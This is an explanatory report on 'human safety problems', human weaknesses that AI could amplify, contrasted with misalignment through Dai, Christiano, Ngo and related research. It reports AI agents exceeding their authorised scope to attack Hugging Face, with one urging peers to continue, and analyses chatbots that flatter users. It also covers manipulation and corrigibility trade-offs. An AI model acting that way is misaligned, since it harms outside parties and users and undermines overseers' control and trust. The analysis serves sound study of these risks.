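# Human safety problems: existential risk from human weaknesses that AI amplifies, compared with misalignment

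## What human safety problems are

Human safety problems are ways in which human values, judgement or institutions fail dangerously, especially when artificial intelligence (AI) gives people new power, puts them in new situations or exposes them to new influences. The name comes from Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI risk on internet forums since the field's early days. In 2018 he argued that people probably share many of the weaknesses researchers study in AI systems, so an AI that serves its users faithfully could still lead to catastrophe.

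Suppose the leaders of a rich country ask a very capable AI to work out which way of life their citizens would enjoy most, and then to build it. The AI does what they ask, hides nothing, and would stop as soon as anyone told it to. It builds a virtual world so absorbing that people who try it stop wanting anything else. The leaders would have refused the plan if they had thought it over carefully beforehand, but within a generation nobody cares to ask whether this was a good use of a civilisation.

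### The basic terms

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. Bostrom wrote that a Nazi-style Reich lasting a decade would be horrible but would fall outside this definition, because humanity could eventually recover. His later paper *Existential Risk* refers to the potential for "desirable" future development. The word "desirable" matters for human safety problems because a civilisation can survive and grow rich while losing most of what would have made its future worth having. The virtual world would be an existential catastrophe of this sort if nobody ever left it.

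"Alignment" has had several meanings. Paul Christiano, who did most to establish the narrow one, explained on the podcast AXRP (2021) that an AI is "intent aligned" if it is trying to do what people want it to do, and misaligned if it is not. His usual example of misalignment is an AI that wants the long-run future to contain a lot of paperclips, while humanity wants to flourish. An intent-aligned AI can still make mistakes. In an example from Christiano's earlier writing, an assistant who buys apples for someone who prefers oranges is still aligned if the assistant was trying to get what that person wanted. From here on, "aligned" has this meaning, and an AI's "principal" is the person or group it acts for. The AI that built the virtual world was aligned with its principals.

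Three more terms come from machine learning. Distributional shift is a change from the conditions in which a system learned to conditions it has not met. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives the example of a robot whose strategies for cleaning an office might be dangerous on a factory floor. Reward hacking means earning a reward in a way that defeats its purpose. In the same paper's example, a robot rewarded for seeing no mess could disable its own vision. An adversarial example is an input, found by search, that makes a system give a badly wrong answer. For instance, an image classifier may mistake a panda for a gibbon after the photograph's pixels are changed by amounts too small to see.

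Amodei and colleagues treat distributional shift and reward hacking as sources of accidents, which they describe as cases where a human designer had some task in mind but the system produced something harmful and unexpected. They take the designer's intention as the standard for judging the system. Dai asked what happens if the human is unreliable in the same ways as the machine.

### Dai's analogy

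Dai first put the question to the safety team at DeepMind, Google's AI company. Vika (2018), in *New safety research agenda*, had shared the team's plan on the forum LessWrong. Under the plan, an AI would learn what a user wants from the user's feedback, and then pursue it. Dai asked in the comments how the team thought about the fact that the user may not be safe either. He wrote that people have shown themselves to be safe only in a narrow range of environments, and that a very intelligent AI might quickly move its user far outside that range. Jan Leike, then at DeepMind, replied that this was obviously important and that the team was thinking about it. The team's paper left the problem out because the team wanted to concentrate on aligning a single agent with a single user, which it considered the hardest technical part.

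Dai did not think the problem could be divided so neatly. He answered with a thought experiment in which the user is itself an AI. This AI has learned sensible values for a small range of situations, and outside that range it returns a mixture of "I don't know" and random guesses. A second AI tries to help by finding whatever the first one rates highest.

For example, suppose the user rates a hundred familiar options accurately, and the best is worth 10. The user also rates a million unfamiliar options, most of them worth nothing, at random between 0 and 100. The helper picks the highest-rated option, which will almost certainly be an unfamiliar one that scored close to 100 by luck. A wider search makes this worse because it includes more options that the user rates at random. This helper would count as aligned under a definition that ignores the user's own defects, and Dai expected many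 people to find that unacceptable.

In December 2018 Dai set out the idea in two short posts. In the first, he argued that many AI safety problems are likely to have counterparts in humans. Designers therefore shouldn't assume that humans are safe and then try to prove that humans plus an increasingly powerful AI are safe too. They should also check whether their designs make human weaknesses worse than other designs would. Dai also saw an opportunity, because AI might take over power from people who are probably unsafe, or support the safety mechanisms people already have, such as moral and philosophical reflection. In the same post he warned that AI may speed up the kinds of intellectual work that people know how to specify as well-defined problems more than it speeds up philosophy, which people need to decide what to do with the results.

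The second post was about value corruption, a change in someone's values that they would reject after careful reflection in good conditions. An aligned AI could accidentally cause it by giving people power faster than their moral development can keep up, or by offering them things they cannot resist. Other people's AIs could also cause it deliberately. Dai thought attackers would have an easier job than defenders, because an AI can easily check whether a target has adopted a view, but nobody knows how to distinguish manipulation from useful information.

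An unfamiliar moral situation is the human counterpart of distributional shift. When one reader of the first post trusted gut instinct over reflection, Dai replied with the case of someone playing a game on a very powerful computer who discovers that the game has accidentally evolved creatures that seem to be sentient. Is it all right to shut the game down? Does saving it first help if the player never means to resume it? Does it matter if identical creatures live on in other copies? Instincts formed in a world without such creatures are not a reliable guide here. Leaving everything running is not safe either, because if that is the wrong answer, it could waste resources that would have created more value elsewhere.

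The human equivalent of an adversarial example is an argument that is wrong but extremely persuasive. An AI can produce one without intending harm. If a user asks for help with a moral question and the AI searches for whatever the user will find most convincing, it can find a wrong argument that the user accepts, much as a search over pixels can find an image that fools a classifier. Dai tentatively offered Nazism, conspiracy theories and cults as cases in which people have already exploited such weaknesses in one another without AI.

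Reward hacking resembles addiction. A drug produces the feeling that normally accompanies something good, without the good thing itself. Issawiki's *Human safety problem*, an entry in a wiki of research notes, makes this comparison in a table that its writer labels speculative. The table also compares distributional shift to the gap between modern life and the conditions in which humans evolved. Dai's own examples were more powerful versions of video game and social media addiction.

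The analogy between humans and AIs made Dai trust people much less. He had thought that humans probably have something like software bugs, which cause bad behaviour in rare cases. He came to think that they probably behave sensibly only in a small, hard-to-define region of possible situations, with bad behaviour all around it. Issawiki quotes his description of a human as "a really badly designed AI with a convoluted architecture that nobody understands". Dai's change of view is a large one to base on an analogy, and some researchers think the likeness is weaker than it looks. The analogy gives a reason to look for such failures but doesn't show how common or severe they are, and Dai himself has asked for empirical evidence of how much of a problem this is.

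### Ngo's restatement and the dispute over scope

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, was struck at a 2019 conference on beneficial AI by how varied the participants' reasons were for thinking AI safety important. He counted at least six arguments, any of which a person can believe without believing the others. Three concern AI systems that end up pursuing the wrong things: an AI that maximises a badly specified goal may seize control, nobody knows how to give an AI a chosen goal, even one everyone agrees on, and ordinary commercial competition may fill the economy with AIs too complex for people to correct. Another is just that AI will have a very large impact of some kind, and so deserves study. The other two are about people, which Ngo called "the human safety problem" and "misuse and vulnerabilities".

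Ngo used "the human safety problem" to mean the claim that no human is safe, where a safe person is one whose absolute power would produce good futures in the long term. If so, an AI that carries out the values of even a very altruistic person is not enough. The everyday version of the claim is that power corrupts, and that much of morality depends on how people want to appear to others. Ngo thought a subtler version was stronger. Treating people as mostly rational agents with stable values makes sense in daily life, but not when they face addictive stimuli or strange moral predicaments. His extreme case was a single brain running for a billion years. Its values would very likely drift until the original person would not endorse them, yet a good long-run future needs some person, or succession of people, to keep acceptable values for that long.

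Ngo conceded that trusting a committee instead of one person would probably reduce the variation, but said a committee runs into the well-known problems of democracy as it grows. He also knew of no institution likely to hold up over millennia. However, he noted that AI might reduce the drift, and that people might be able to postpone the problem until civilisation is stable.

The nearer dangers involved misuse and vulnerabilities. People might use AI to invent weapons faster than they learn to coordinate, to keep a totalitarian government in power through automated surveillance, or to run very large projects such as climate engineering without checking them carefully enough.

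Dai objected that these two arguments were aspects of the same problem, which is that humans aren't safe agents. He argued that if an AI with an otherwise beneficial goal invented a technology that unexpectedly destroyed everyone, people would call that a failure of AI safety, so it makes sense to call the same carelessness in humans a failure of human safety. Researchers also treat coordination between AIs as a safety problem, and failed coordination between people is the human equivalent.

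Another forum reader described misuse as a problem of people who are careless or malevolent in the everyday sense, and the human safety problem as the suspicion that everybody is careless or malevolent once they have enough power and the situation is weird enough. Ngo endorsed this distinction and added an example in which a few exceptionally benevolent and wise people rule the whole world, with an AI that obeys their practical commands but cannot help them with ethics. The misuse argument no longer applies in that case, but the human safety argument still does, because nobody knows of a form of government that is very likely to work well in the long term.

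Dai accepted that the distinction was real and still wanted one name for both, since "AI safety" also takes in short-term and long-term problems. He had written mostly about the long term, he explained, because the short-term problems were already widely recognised. (Ngo later stopped regarding his narrower version as an AI safety problem.)

From here on, this report uses "human safety problem" in Dai's wider sense. Ngo's distinction is clear in a thought experiment but hard to apply in practice, as *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) illustrates. This philosophy paper is about artificial general intelligence, by which it means an AI powerful enough to dominate humanity. If such a system were aligned, the people controlling it might have far more power than any present technology gives, and plausibly no human can be trusted with that much. This is very close to Ngo's human safety argument, but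 the paper calls the outcome a "misuse catastrophe". Official surveys use different categories again. For example, the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts manipulation under malicious use and threats to human autonomy under systemic risks, and has no heading for human weakness itself.

The term is broad enough to cover almost any disaster involving AI, since a human mistake is nearly always involved somewhere. Calling a disaster a human safety problem therefore explains little unless we specify which human weakness contributed and how AI made it worse.

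### The 2025 list

Dai returned to the subject in November 2025 with *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*. Readers of his post *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems*, about dangers that decision-makers do not see or understand, had asked him for examples. One part of the new post covers "human-AI safety", which he describes as existential risks and risks of vast suffering that arise from the interaction between human nature and AI design.

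The list starts with differences and conflicts between people's values. An AI can serve one principal perfectly at everyone else's expense. The next entry is Dai's view that morality is often the product of status games, which amplify random aspects of human value with frightening results. In a simple case, members of a sect would win esteem by being stricter than their neighbours, and a powerful AI aligned with the sect would help it impose the resulting morality on others. Zero-sum values are a separate entry, also illustrated by status. If two people each want to rank above the other, an AI cannot satisfy both, however much wealth or ability it has.

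The other entries fall under distributional shift. One is corruption by power. Dai has in mind people who rule future space colonies or vast virtual environments, and writes that power may corrupt them or may reveal what they were already like. These possibilities call for different precautions, because protecting a ruler's present values does not help if those values were never safe.

The last entry is manipulation of humans by AI, both intentional and unintentional. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) uses the term "performative target shift" for something close to the unintentional kind, in which AI systems change the preferences and values people use to evaluate them. User approval then becomes poor evidence that an AI has served users well, since the AI may have produced the approval. Manipulation has also drawn much of the later interest in the topic. The forum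 LessWrong has a page, *Human-AI Safety*, that gathers posts under Dai's label. The post there with by far the most votes is "The Rise of Parasitic AI", and another by the same writer is a case study of how AI manipulates.

This part of the list has no separate entry for collective failure, although conflict between values comes close. Dai puts related problems under strategy, including the difficulty of winning an AI race while keeping to safety constraints. The wider scope includes them. For example, two governments with perfectly obedient AIs may each build a weapon that both would rather see banned, even if neither has corrupt values or a manipulated leader.

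Human safety problems arise in four ways, ordered here from the individual to whole societies. First, people's values fail when they gain new power or face unfamiliar situations. Second, AI meant to help people distorts their judgement. Third, people deliberately use AI to manipulate others. Fourth, groups make bad collective decisions, which obedient AI then carries out.

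## How human safety problems differ from misalignment

Two questions separate most human safety problems from most cases of misalignment. The intention question is whether the AI tried to do what its principal intended. The endorsement question is whether the principal, or the other people affected, would endorse the result after thinking it over with accurate information, enough time and nobody manipulating them. There are four combinations of answers.

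| | People would endorse the result | People would not endorse the result |
|---|---|---|
| **The AI tries to do what its principal intends** | An assistant books the trip its user had in mind | A ruler's AI obeys an order to round up opponents; an AI writes a wrong but persuasive argument on request |
| **The AI pursues something else** | An AI ignores an order to shell a city, and the ruler is later glad | An agent goes beyond its authorised scope and attacks an outside company |

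In 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This case belongs in the bottom right. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* quotes one of the agents saying that the attack was outside the intended scope, that its peers were doing it anyway, and that they should continue. Nobody had asked for the attack, and agents that followed their instructions would not have carried it out.

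The ruler's AI is the opposite case, because making it more obedient makes things worse. It also shows why the endorsement question has to cover the people affected. A cruel enough ruler might think about the arrests for years and still approve of them, so they would pass a test based only on the principal's approval. Including everyone affected is difficult too, since almost any large decision hurts somebody. A family whose village disappears under a reservoir may never endorse the dam. The test is therefore more useful for disasters that nearly everyone would reject than for ordinary political disputes.

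An AI can mislead a user with a persuasive argument without intending any harm. For example, a user might ask for the most convincing answer on whether insects can suffer, and the AI, trying to help, might find one with a subtle error that neither of them notices. The user then accepts a belief they would drop if they saw the error.

The top right also contains ordinary mistakes. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), Christiano notes that an aligned assistant could misread an instruction, miss a side effect, fail to realise that its principal would mind the side effect, or even build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. Sometimes nobody could have foreseen the harm. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* gives an example in which an AI helps a drug company improve how a protein binds, which looks harmless. Later a new pathogen turns out to rely on a closely related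 interaction, which makes the work dangerous. The AI was aligned and the result was bad, but this is not a human safety problem because no one's values or judgement failed. The two answers narrow a case down, but to call it a human safety problem we still have to find a human failing that contributed to it.

### Problems with the two questions

The intention question only works if we settle what the principal intended before we look at the outcome. Otherwise almost any harm can be called unintended in hindsight and counted as misalignment. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* illustrates this with a hypothetical AI that invents the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. The AI did what people wanted by the standards of 2000, but if transformers later caused severe harm, judging it by consequences alone would make it misaligned in retrospect. The paper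 recommends judging actions by what was knowable at the time, as negligence law does.

A forum reader replying to Dai's post on value corruption raised a difficulty for the endorsement question. We can check an image classifier's label against the actual panda, but a person's values seem to be their own standard, so it is unclear what it would mean for them to be wrong. The test addresses this by comparing what someone accepts now with what they would accept after reflection.

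Christiano and Dai disagreed about what that comparison measures. Christiano described the problem as society's values changing over time, with people having preferences about how they change. Dai thought this assumed too much about morality. He wrote that mathematicians want their beliefs to be true, rather than just having preferences about how those beliefs evolve, and that the same may hold for ethics. If there are true values to find, a civilisation that reflects badly could miss them entirely, and the loss would be greater than if it had developed in a direction it didn't prefer.

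The test applies on either view, but nobody can run it, because nobody can observe what a person would endorse after ideal reflection. We can guess with confidence about mass arrests, but with much less confidence about a virtual world that its inhabitants love.

### The flattering chatbot

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a frank opinion of a business plan with an obvious flaw, and the chatbot says the plan is excellent. On the intention question, this is misalignment because the user didn't get the frank opinion they wanted, but the fault probably began with people.

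Companies commonly train chatbots on human approval, which can turn a mild human weakness into a consistent fault in the AI. People choose which of two answers they prefer, a second model learns to predict their choices, and training then pushes the chatbot towards answers that the second model scores highly. If raters prefer the flattering answer to the accurate one 55 times out of 100, the second model learns to score flattery slightly higher. A chatbot trained hard enough on that score will flatter people nearly every time, not just 55% of the time, because flattery is always the better-scoring choice.

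This is an example of a general problem with training on an imperfect stand-in for what people want. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* cites Gao and colleagues (2023), who found that optimising such a stand-in more strongly improved performance on the real measure at first and then made it worse.

In Christiano's plan for training powerful AI, people work with AI assistants to supervise the training of more capable systems. He distinguishes two roles for people in this plan. Some first teach the AI how to reason helpfully, because nobody understands helpful reasoning well enough to write it down. Later, other people use the finished AI to get what they want.

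Building an intent-aligned AI requires dealing with weaknesses in the people who teach it, but weaknesses in its users remain afterwards. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, had hoped that training an AI's supervisors would remove these human problems. Christiano replied that trained supervisors might help with the teaching but cannot replace the users, who will still want whatever they want.

The flattering chatbot involves both roles. It learned to flatter because its raters liked agreement, and the flattery works because the user likes it too. If the user rates the answer highly and the company trains on that rating, the flattery gets worse.

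Whether the chatbot is misaligned also depends on who the principal is. If the company wanted its chatbot to keep people talking, and flattery does that, the chatbot is aligned with the company but misaligned with the user. If the user had asked for praise, the case would again belong in the top right cell of the table.

### What "alignment" covers

So far the test has relied on the narrow meaning of alignment, which *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* treats as a matter of the AI's motives, separate from its knowledge and ability. Christiano preferred this to a broader definition partly because he thought the broader one included many problems that were less urgent and needed different techniques.

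Dai objected that this moved problems he considered crucial out of "alignment" and implied that they mattered less. He had in mind helping people understand their own values and defending those values against manipulation by other AIs. Christiano agreed that a definition is a bad way to set research priorities, but he wanted to be able to discuss conceptually different problems separately.

Dai preferred to use "alignment" broadly, to mean the whole problem of developing advanced AI so that running it leads to good outcomes. He traced this usage to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Christiano doubted that many people used the word this way. He also objected that it would include problems that would exist without AI, which seemed to him as odd as including physics problems.

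Dai answered that a problem should count if, and only if, AI makes it much worse or some element of AI design may be the best way to reduce it. This rule is sensible for human safety problems too. It includes addiction to AI-optimised virtual worlds and excludes a quarrel between neighbours over a fence. Dai also suggested calling the narrow problem "AI motivation", but Christiano thought most people already meant that by "alignment". Christiano eventually settled on "intent alignment".

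Christiano called even the narrow definition "extremely imprecise" and thought "what H wants", where H is the human operator, was harder to pin down than "trying". One critic asked about an AI that infers a person's goals from their behaviour, starts from bad assumptions about how people behave, and ends up with a completely wrong goal. The AI could be trying to do what the person wants and getting it wrong, or it could be pursuing something else, and its actions could be the same either way. For systems like this, there may be no clear answer to what the AI is trying to do.

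Most of the table changes under a much more ambitious definition of alignment. In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field, proposed that a powerful AI should act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, to the extent that their wishes then agreed. An AI aligned in this sense would not round up the ruler's opponents, because it would not be aiming to carry out the ruler's order. It would not build the virtual world if people would have rejected it on reflection. It would have no reason to give the user the insect argument if it could see the error. The intention and endorsement questions become nearly the same, and much of what Dai calls human safety becomes part of alignment. Dai cites Yudkowsky's proposal as an early idea that took the problem of unsafe humans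 seriously.

Some human safety problems remain even with an AI that follows people's idealised values. Extrapolating those values has to start from real people, and some of their errors may survive the process. A cult member's idealised self might still be a cult member if the process gives too much weight to their starting beliefs. Somebody also has to choose to build such an AI, and a government that wants obedience has little reason to.

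In a more recent forum discussion, one contributor claimed that almost nobody is working on AI that solves ethics and then behaves ethically, because nearly everyone is trying to get AI to do what people want. Another argued that a superintelligence with adequate values would probably solve the remaining problems by itself. Both could be right, in which case building such an AI might largely solve human safety problems, but very few researchers are trying to build one.

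Gabriel and Keeling (2025) propose, more modestly, aligning AI with principles from a fair process, since people's values differ. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* calls this more plausible than assuming one correct set of values, but objects that it only moves the difficulty to defining a fair process. The people running the process would also have the same weaknesses as before.

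### Ngo's change of mind

In a note he later added to the top of his 2019 post, Ngo writes that he now regards his three arguments about AI pursuing the wrong things, and the stronger form of his argument from AI's large impact, as parts of one "second species" argument. According to this argument, humans control the world because of their intelligence, so much more intelligent AIs will probably end up in control unless people find a reliable way to prevent it. He also writes that he doesn't really think of the human safety problem as an AI safety problem any more.

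He gives no reason there, but his earlier views suggest one. The second species argument is about humans losing control to AI, whereas the human safety problem can arise even when an AI faithfully carries out the values of a very altruistic person. He had also suggested in 2019 that the problem might be left until civilisation is stable. Christiano has openly taken a similar position, writing that the way values change over time "isn't really a problem about AI at all", only one of many issues that AI affects. Ngo may or may not agree with him. In any case, the note is about which field the problem belongs to, which doesn't affect how dangerous the problem is.

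### Corrigibility

Solutions to the two kinds of problem conflict most sharply over corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let its principals correct it, redirect it or shut it down. Corrigibility is a valuable fallback against misalignment because operators can stop an agent that starts attacking an outside company. But it also lets a ruler correct an AI that hesitates to round up opponents.

One forum reader thought that a corrigible AI is neither aligned nor misaligned, because it follows its operators' orders and wishes rather than a lasting goal of its own. If so, how good the results are depends heavily on who the operators are.

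Dai's posts on human safety were partly a response to a hopeful scenario in which corrigible AIs each obey their own user. Some users care about getting philosophy right, and their AIs keep them safe and secure them a fair share of the universe's resources until they have worked it out. If enough users are like this, most of the future goes well. But those users would have to stay sane and unmanipulated for a very long time while holding unfamiliar power, and Dai wanted to show how hard that would be.

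Dai wrote that corrigibility is in some ways opposed to safety. Christiano replied that an AI can be corrigible by anyone we choose. If people in the real world are a poor choice, it could accept correction from an idealised version of them, such as people in a safe environment. On this view, corrigibility doesn't conflict with safety, but we still have to decide who should correct the AI.

Dai was not fully convinced. He answered that even idealised humans may not be perfectly safe, and that relying on an explicit understanding of how good philosophical reasoning works might be safer still. He also thought corrigibility seemed to conflict with AIs being transparent to one another, and so with their ability to cooperate. He didn't spell out why, but an AI that will do whatever its principal says next can't easily prove to another AI that it will keep a promise.

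Christiano's answer removes the contradiction but has a practical drawback. If the idealised humans are only hypothetical, the AI can't consult them and has to predict what they would say. When a real engineer presses the stop button, the AI stops only if it predicts that the idealised humans would want it to. If bad training has made its predictions wrong, the engineer can't correct it, and that is when we want corrigibility. Letting the real engineer overrule the AI restores the protection, but then a corrupt engineer can overrule it too. Until people can check such predictions reliably, designers have to decide which of these two failures is worse.

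### Other ways to divide the risks

Most surveys of AI risk don't address either of the two questions. By 2019 it was common to sort the risks into accidents, where an AI behaves in ways nobody intended, and misuse, where people use it unethically. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued that this leaves out structure, meaning the incentives and environment in which people make decisions. Their historical example is the European railways before the First World War. The trains ran as intended, but their interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. This may have helped to start the war, although historians still debate how much it mattered.

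They also describe the self-driving Uber car that killed someone in 2018. Commentators first blamed its vision system. Later investigations showed that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the emergency brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the project. The crash looks like an accident but has a structural cause. On the two questions, the car ran as the engineers had set it up, and nobody would endorse the result. The human failing was accepting a danger to other people to protect the project.

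Zwetsloot and Dafoe focus mainly on pressures that would lead even competent and well-meaning people to take risks. Dai's category adds the possibility that people are not well-meaning, or will not stay that way. The leaders' virtual world is therefore hard to place in the three-part scheme, since the AI worked as intended, the leaders meant well, and no competitor was pressuring them.

Negligence is also hard to classify. One reader of the forum post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* took it to mean that much of the existential risk may come from negligent but unintended events, which fall between accident and misuse. Shah pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" suggests that no particular person or organisation was at fault. The two-question test doesn't assess blame and can give the same answers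 for a careless principal and an unlucky one, so a court would need more than this test to tell them apart.

In *TASRA* (2023), Critch and Russell sort risks by accountability, meaning whose actions led to the risk, whether those people acted together, and whether they acted deliberately. One of their six types covers harm for which nobody in particular is responsible, such as the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and reduced the value of the US stock market by more than a trillion dollars in minutes. The other five depend on what the technology's creators intended and how well it serves those intentions.

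Asking whether an AI serves its principal is close to asking whether it does what its creator intended, but the principal and the creator can be different people. If a ruler buys an AI that a company meant for medical research and uses it to hunt dissidents, the AI faithfully serves the ruler, who is its principal, but works against its creator's intentions.

*TASRA* also warns that a classification scheme can be complete but useless, such as one that sorts all risks by whether the day of the month is a prime number. A useful scheme has to reveal new risks or suggest what to do about them. The two questions are useful because they help show whether better intent alignment would have prevented the harm. It would have prevented the harm done by the agents that broke into Hugging Face, but not the harm in the ruler's case. In the chatbot's case, it would fix the AI's part of the problem.

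The International AI Safety Report's headings make it easy to miss when two risks depend on the same human weakness. A propagandist who exploits people's liking for being agreed with comes under malicious use, while a chatbot that does the same by accident fits better under threats to autonomy.

### Whether alignment would be enough

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* raises a third challenge to alignment. It argues that alignment has no single fixed target, that nobody can guarantee it in open-ended use, and that even aligned systems can do serious harm together.

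The claim about guarantees concerns misalignment. For sufficiently general kinds of AI, no procedure can decide in every case whether a system will meet a given alignment standard on all possible inputs. This is a worst-case result, and the paper accepts that it may not hold for narrow tasks. It also argues that rare failures add up, since a system that fails once in a million uses will fail about a hundred times in a hundred million.

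The claim about groups of aligned systems is closer to Dai's subject. In one study the paper cites, Shen and colleagues built organisations of AI agents trained to follow Anthropic's written principles for its Claude models. The organisations met business goals better than single agents did, but scored worse on ethics. In another, De Marzo and colleagues found that agents' tendency to conform could pull a population towards the opposite of the position each agent took by default. The paper acknowledges that none of the studies showed that the individual agents were perfectly aligned. The studies are therefore decent evidence that training agents individually doesn't make a group behave well, but weaker evidence about what truly aligned agents would do.

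Some of the harm the paper describes does not require bad values. Ensign and colleagues (2018) describe how a predictive policing program sends more police to an area, where they record more crime, which leads the program to send still more. This loop can keep escalating even if the police record crime accurately wherever they go. The problem is technical if the department notices the loop and corrects for it, but human if the department keeps trusting the figures because they justify its budget.

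The paper considers the objection that alignment is supposed to prevent catastrophes, not every bad effect of AI. It replies that small changes in a complex society can interact and grow in ways nobody foresees, so we can't identify the catastrophic risks in advance. That is a good reason to keep monitoring AI systems after their release, but it doesn't show that harms like runaway policing are likely to become existential. To show that, we need to look at particular human weaknesses and how far AI could amplify them.

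## Human values under new power and in unfamiliar situations

People learn what to value in a narrow range of situations, such as families, jobs, illnesses and quarrels, among people who cannot be copied or brought back to life. Within this range they can often tell when a moral judgement is bad, because they have seen how similar choices turned out. An aligned AI could quickly take them outside this range by inventing things that nobody has had to judge before. Dai accepts that new technology would do this even without AI, but he expects AI to widen the gap between invention and moral understanding.

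Dai suggests that our values apply to our mental models of the world and not to the world directly. Someone deciding whether to rescue a drowning child has a good model of the situation, but someone deciding whether two people may merge their minds into one has to borrow a model from something more familiar. Merging may seem fine if it is compared to marriage, and terrible if it is compared to two deaths and a birth. The answer depends on which comparison comes to mind first, so the same person may give contradictory answers on different days. Dai thinks this sort of failure already happens in ordinary life, and suggests that many ineffective charities succeed because they exploit weaknesses in how people judge whether they are helping.

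Knowing the facts about an unfamiliar situation may not be enough to judge it well. Shah gives the example of the journalist Christopher Hitchens, who considered waterboarding an acceptable interrogation technique, then agreed to undergo it and quickly changed his mind. He must already have known it was very unpleasant, since that was the point of using it.

Hitchens could correct his mistake, but some choices, like the leaders' virtual world, remove the chance of correction. Shah's example is a paradise where everyone constantly takes pleasant drugs with no side effects, and nobody is likely to check whether this was what they had wanted.

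### The creatures in the game

Dai's case of the computer game with seemingly sentient creatures shows where moral intuitions give out. May the player switch it off?

The closest familiar act is killing, which suggests that the answer is no. But the game separates four things that nearly always happen together in an ordinary killing: the victim's experiences stop, they stop permanently, the victim loses a future, and the world loses someone unique.

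If the player saves the game first and plans to resume it later, this seems like giving the creatures a general anaesthetic. A player who saves the game but never means to resume it leaves the same file on the disk, so if the first case is sleep and the second is death, they differ only in the player's plans. A player who cannot save the game might still know the random seed, a short number from which the computer could generate the same creatures again. It is hard to say whether writing down this number preserves the creatures.

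Deleting one of two identical copies is even harder to judge. It does no harm if all that matters is that these creatures exist somewhere, but it destroys half of the good experience if the total amount matters. Many people may lean towards the first view when the creatures are happy. But if the creatures are in agony, that view implies that starting a second copy does no harm, which is much harder to accept. We could say that duplicates count only when they suffer, but we would need a reason, and we have none from ordinary life because people don't come in duplicates.

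One reader tried to answer Dai's questions with a principle from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who opposes the irreversible destruction of unique knowledge, thoughts and perspectives. Under this principle, the player may switch the game off only after saving it, and only if there is a chance of resuming it. The player may also delete a duplicate to free up resources for preserving other unique things. The reader wasn't sure how the principle applied to the seed.

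Dai replied by imagining a universe that consists only of two isolated computers with one creature in each. One creature can press a button that blows up the other computer, and will get a small reward for it. Aaronson's reason for protecting the second creature is that its destruction would deprive everyone else of what it knows. But the only other creature is the one with the button, which never had access to that knowledge, so the principle gives it no reason not to press. Dai then supposed that the first creature can read the second one's experiences, and that the second is suffering terribly with no end in sight. Now the principle implies that the first creature should leave the button alone, because the sufferer is an irreplaceable source of knowledge. The reader answered that the principle was only meant to make sense in a variety of realistic cases. That is a reasonable defence of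 it as an everyday guide, but the player needs guidance for an unusual case.

Dai guessed that the player may switch the game off only if the creatures would otherwise have more bad experiences than good ones and their value to others doesn't make up for this. He said he was really unsure.

If the game runs a thousand times faster than the outside world and is left running while somebody works out the answer, a week of thought outside is about 19 years inside. Miserable creatures would suffer for all of that time, and even if the creatures are happy, the delay may waste a computer that could have supported far more happy lives. Pausing the game is probably better because it keeps most options open. However, pausing is one of the acts in dispute, and if nobody ever lifts the pause, the result is the same as in the case where the player saves the game and never resumes it.

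An AI advising the player would be in a similar position. Dai points out that it may not know the right answer, or how to ask its user without corrupting the user's values. It could describe the game as a world in danger or as a program that wastes electricity, and the user's answer could depend on which description it chose. A very cautious AI might do nothing, or make many poor choices because they seem safe, while a less cautious one might change the user's values despite trying hard not to.

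### Whether power corrupts or reveals

The player also has absolute power over the creatures, and power could make people behave badly even in a familiar world. It might corrupt them, as when a ruler surrounded by obedient people gradually stops caring what they think, or it might reveal what they were already like. There may also be a selection effect, where the people who seek and obtain power are worse than average to begin with.

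If researchers choose at random who gets power, and those people then cheat more, selection cannot be the cause. We still wouldn't know whether power changed their values or only removed the fear that had kept them honest.

*Cheating at the Top* (Kim and Guinote, 2021) reports five studies with 1,366 participants in total. In one, 204 students rolled a die twice in private and received a raffle ticket for every point they reported. The researchers couldn't tell whether any particular student had lied, but students who described themselves as more dominant, meaning forceful in getting their way, reported higher totals. The correlation was modest, at about 0.26.

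In another study, Kim and Guinote had 179 employees roll a virtual die five times and report their total, with at least 14 points needed to qualify for well-paid extra work. The total was fixed at 12, but 35% lied and claimed 14 or more. People with power at work were somewhat more likely to lie. They were also more dominant on average, and the link between power and lying was no longer statistically significant after accounting for dominance. However, the estimated effect of power fell by only about a sixth, so this is only weak evidence for selection. The study was probably too small to distinguish a slightly smaller effect from no effect.

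Two of the other studies assigned power at random. One measured cheating, and the other measured how readily people excused wrongdoing. Different kinds of power had inconsistent effects. Kim and Guinote suggest that the link between power and dishonesty may come from the kind of people who gain powerful positions. They also describe earlier research in which power seemed to reveal existing differences between people. Students who cared about keeping their fair share of benefits used power selfishly, while students willing to benefit others did not.

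*When those who know do share* (2019) tested the hypothesis that power causes a different kind of selfishness, keeping important information to oneself, and found no convincing evidence for it. Only the first experiment, which had a small sample, gave the hypothesis some support. The paper suggests that power may have this effect only under certain conditions, but calls its explanations largely speculative.

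A 2023 review, *On power and its corrupting effects*, is more pessimistic. It links power to hormonal changes and reports that power and testosterone interact in predicting corruption. But its biological argument that power corrupts needs better support. The review also repeats the claim that standing or sitting in an expansive "power pose" raises testosterone and tolerance for risk. A larger replication in 2015 found that the poses made people feel more powerful but didn't change their hormones or their willingness to take risks. Dana Carney, who led the original study, said in 2016 that she no longer believed the effects were real.

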